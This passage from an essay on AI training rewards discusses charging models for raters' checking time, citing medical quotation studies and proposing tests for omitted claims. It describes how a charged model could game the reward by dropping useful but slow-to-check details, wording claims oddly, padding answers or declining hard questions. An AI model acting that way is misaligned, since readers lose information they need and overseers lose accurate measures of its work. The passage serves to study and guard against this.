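Developers might hope to keep all the content and make it easy to check by requiring a quotation for every claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well models can do this in medicine. They gave 14 models 222 questions and the relevant parts of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model had to answer in two or three sentences and attach a short, exact quotation to every clinical claim.

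Software checked whether the quotations matched the guidelines, and an AI judge decided whether they supported every point in the claim. Two of the researchers labeled 70 cases by hand, and each agreed with the judge about 90 percent of the time. Then an AI model searched the same guideline sections for the missing support. The results for five of the models, as a share of all their claims, were:

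| Model | Had an exact quotation | Fully supported by its quotations | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

A claim with an exact quotation can therefore still leave a rater with work to do, usually because the quotation supported only part of the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 recommended that a pregnant patient start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks to prevent preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start.

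Long sentences were harder to support. Among Claude Opus 5's claims with an exact quotation, the quotations fully supported 59.3 percent of those under 25 words but only 28.1 percent of those with 35 words or more. Length wasn't the only factor, since GPT-5.4 did better than Claude Opus 5 with sentences of similar length.

When Zhang and colleagues asked for quotations that supported every point, rather than short quotations, the share of quoted claims with full support rose by 11.3 percentage points on average, and the quotations became about 27 percent longer. A charge for reading time would push models back toward short quotations, unless developers also charged for the time raters spend looking for what the quotations leave out.

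A full charge creates a different problem, because it can reward the model for leaving out useful details. Suppose a rater needs ten seconds to check a second quotation that supports the starting week, but two minutes to find the support without it. At λ = 0.0375, the charge is about 0.006 if the model adds the quotation, 0.075 if it leaves the detail unsupported, and zero if it drops the detail. Adding the quotation gets the highest reward only if raters value the detail at more than 0.006. The detail is worth much more than that to the patient, but a rater who doesn't know the guideline may not notice that it's missing.

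This was also a favorable test, because the researchers wrote the questions from the guidelines and so knew the answers were there. For many questions, no sentence in the source gives the answer. Even when one does, quoting it can't rule out that the model ignored an important exception elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues stress that a fully supported claim may still be incomplete, outdated or unsafe.

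### Is a claim worth making if nobody can check it?

Someone might defend the charge by arguing that a claim nobody can afford to check isn't worth much to the reader anyway. Whether that is true depends on how often such claims are right and what happens when they are wrong. If a reader acts on a claim without checking it, its value is

p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

where p is the chance that the claim is right. Suppose the reader gains 1 from a correct claim and loses 4 from a wrong one. At p = 0.9 the claim is worth 0.5, and at p = 0.7 it is worth −0.5. The model should leave it out if p is below 0.8.

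Readers often don't know p, and a claim may well be useless to them if they can't check it or judge how reliable it is. But developers can estimate p without checking every claim. For example, experts could spend 20 minutes checking each of 200 claims about the causes of traffic changes, about 67 hours in all, and find that 90 percent are right. Readers could then reasonably rely on similar unchecked claims, as long as the model stays about as accurate.

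Warnings can be worth giving even when they are usually wrong. If an old roof has a 10 percent chance of containing asbestos, a warning might save the owner 20 units of harm when it is right and waste one unit on a test when it is wrong. The warning then has an average net benefit of 1.1 units. The argument for leaving out uncheckable claims is much weaker here, because the reader can respond to the claim by testing it.

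The argument also fails when readers can check something that raters can't. A traffic engineer might need two minutes to judge the claim about the bypass, which took a rater 20 minutes.

Where the argument holds, developers need to avoid counting the same problem twice. Raters may already value a claim less because readers can't rely on it, and the charge would then penalize the answer again for the same reason. To prevent that, developers could ask raters to score an answer as if checking it took no effort.

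In the experiment by Chen, Asai and colleagues, a model lost claims that readers could do without. To find out whether the claims lost under a charge are also dispensable, developers could have experts check a sample of what a charged model leaves out. The charge does little harm if most of those claims are wrong or unimportant, but if most are true and would change readers' decisions, it harms readers more than one would expect from the raters' time alone.

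### Charging only for avoidable effort

One remedy is to charge only for checking time beyond what the claims require:

charge = λ × (checking cost − cost with the cheapest known support for the same claims)

This is an untested design. Suppose a table comparing the town with similar towns would let a rater check the claim about the cause of the traffic change in 12 minutes instead of 20. The claim still adds 0.50 to the answer's value, so including it changes the reward as follows:

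| What the model does | Full charge | Charge for the excess only |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the claim out | 0 | 0 |
| Includes it with support that takes 20 minutes to check | −0.25 | +0.20 |
| Includes it with support that takes 12 minutes to check | +0.05 | +0.50 |

Both charges favor the table, and with the table the claim is worth including even under the full charge. The choice of charge matters if the model hasn't learned to make such tables. It would then do best to leave the claim out under the full charge, while under the excess charge it would include the claim and still have a reason to improve the support.

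To find the known kind of support that is quickest to check, developers could collect many answers that make the same claim and time raters on each kind of support. They should use the typical time for the quickest kind, not the single fastest check. If checks of identical support vary between 9 and 15 minutes by chance, using the fastest as the standard would make the same support look wasteful in other answers. The quickest kind must also be good enough. Otherwise the newspaper summary would become the standard, and the model would be charged six minutes for citing the town's own evaluation.

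Rare claims are hard to charge for because there may be nothing to compare them with. If an answer's own support is the only known example, the excess is zero, so a model could avoid the charge by making unusual claims or wording common ones strangely. Developers could instead estimate the verification effort from similar claims, but they would then have to decide which claims count as similar.

The larger drawback is that the excess charge doesn't limit total checking time. A claim that adds 0.10 to an answer's value isn't worth 12 minutes of a rater's time, valued at 0.45. But if the model gives the best available support for the claim, the excess charge is zero. Developers could keep the full charge for claims that raters consider unnecessary and charge only the excess for the rest. The excess charge suits developers who want better support for the same claims, but not those who mainly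 need to stay within a fixed number of rater hours.

### Rewarding coverage

Developers can also reward answers for including what readers need. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers prepared a checklist of facts for each question before training. They rewarded the model for covering those facts, gave separate rewards for readability and format, and penalized excessive length. Both coverage and precision improved.

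A coverage reward must be large enough to offset the charge. In the bypass example, including the claim about the cause loses 0.25 under the full charge, so covering it must earn more than 0.25. A bonus for the number of facts wouldn't ensure that the model includes this one. In the experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, rewarding detail without relevance produced the most precise answers, but the judge rated them lowest.

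Weighting facts by importance should help. *Beyond Precision* (2026) does this when measuring how many relevant facts an answer includes. It also finds that longer answers can include more of these facts but are often less precise. But a checklist of facts rewards only those someone thought to include, and preparing it takes up some of the expert time the charge was supposed to save.

Training examples can teach a model to leave out less information. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trained a model on answers from which the researchers had removed only enough uncertain details to reach a required level of accuracy. At the strictest level, the trained model still gave some information, while a method that deleted uncertain claims from finished answers deleted everything. Developers could prepare similar examples for the charge by removing only details that aren't worth the time it takes to check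 them.

### Testing for missing claims

The most direct test is to train two models from the same starting point, one with the charge and one without, and compare what they leave out. Experts would list the important claims for each question before seeing either model's answers, and rate each claim's importance and checking time. The results might look like this:

| Important claims left out | Without the charge | With the charge |
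|---|---|---|
| Quick to check | 10% | 12% |
| Slow to check | 20% | 45% |

Here the charge raised omissions by 2 percentage points among claims that are quick to verify and by 25 points among slow ones of similar importance. If both had risen by 10 points, the charged model might just be writing less. A third model trained with a penalty on length would help separate the effect of writing less from the effect of avoiding slow claims. Developers would need roughly 300 slow claims for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the omission rate from 20 to 30 percent, assuming omissions are independent.

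Asking an AI judge whether an answer looks complete may not be enough. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studied AI-written notes of medical consultations. One of the two best methods listed every fact in the transcript and checked whether the note contained each one. Both methods still failed when a note left a fact out of one place but included it in another. The researchers build evaluation tools commercially, and they designed the listing method themselves.

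Software can also check for missing facts without a judge. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) changes one fact in a source and measures how much less likely a model is to write the same summary from the altered source. If the probability hardly changes, the summary probably doesn't depend on that fact. This works when developers have the source, but it can't show that the model should have used a better one. The metrics in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) instead compare an answer with a collection of texts, which can expose an answer that presents only one side of a dispute.

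The comparison should also cover the other three ways of lowering the charge. Developers could record how often each model cites original sources when easier ones are available, and how often it quotes conflicting sources without explaining the conflict. Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims, the share of questions a model declines to answer, and a precision score that counts only relevant claims. A charged model that pads its answers would make more claims but have lower precision, and one that avoids difficult questions would decline a larger share.
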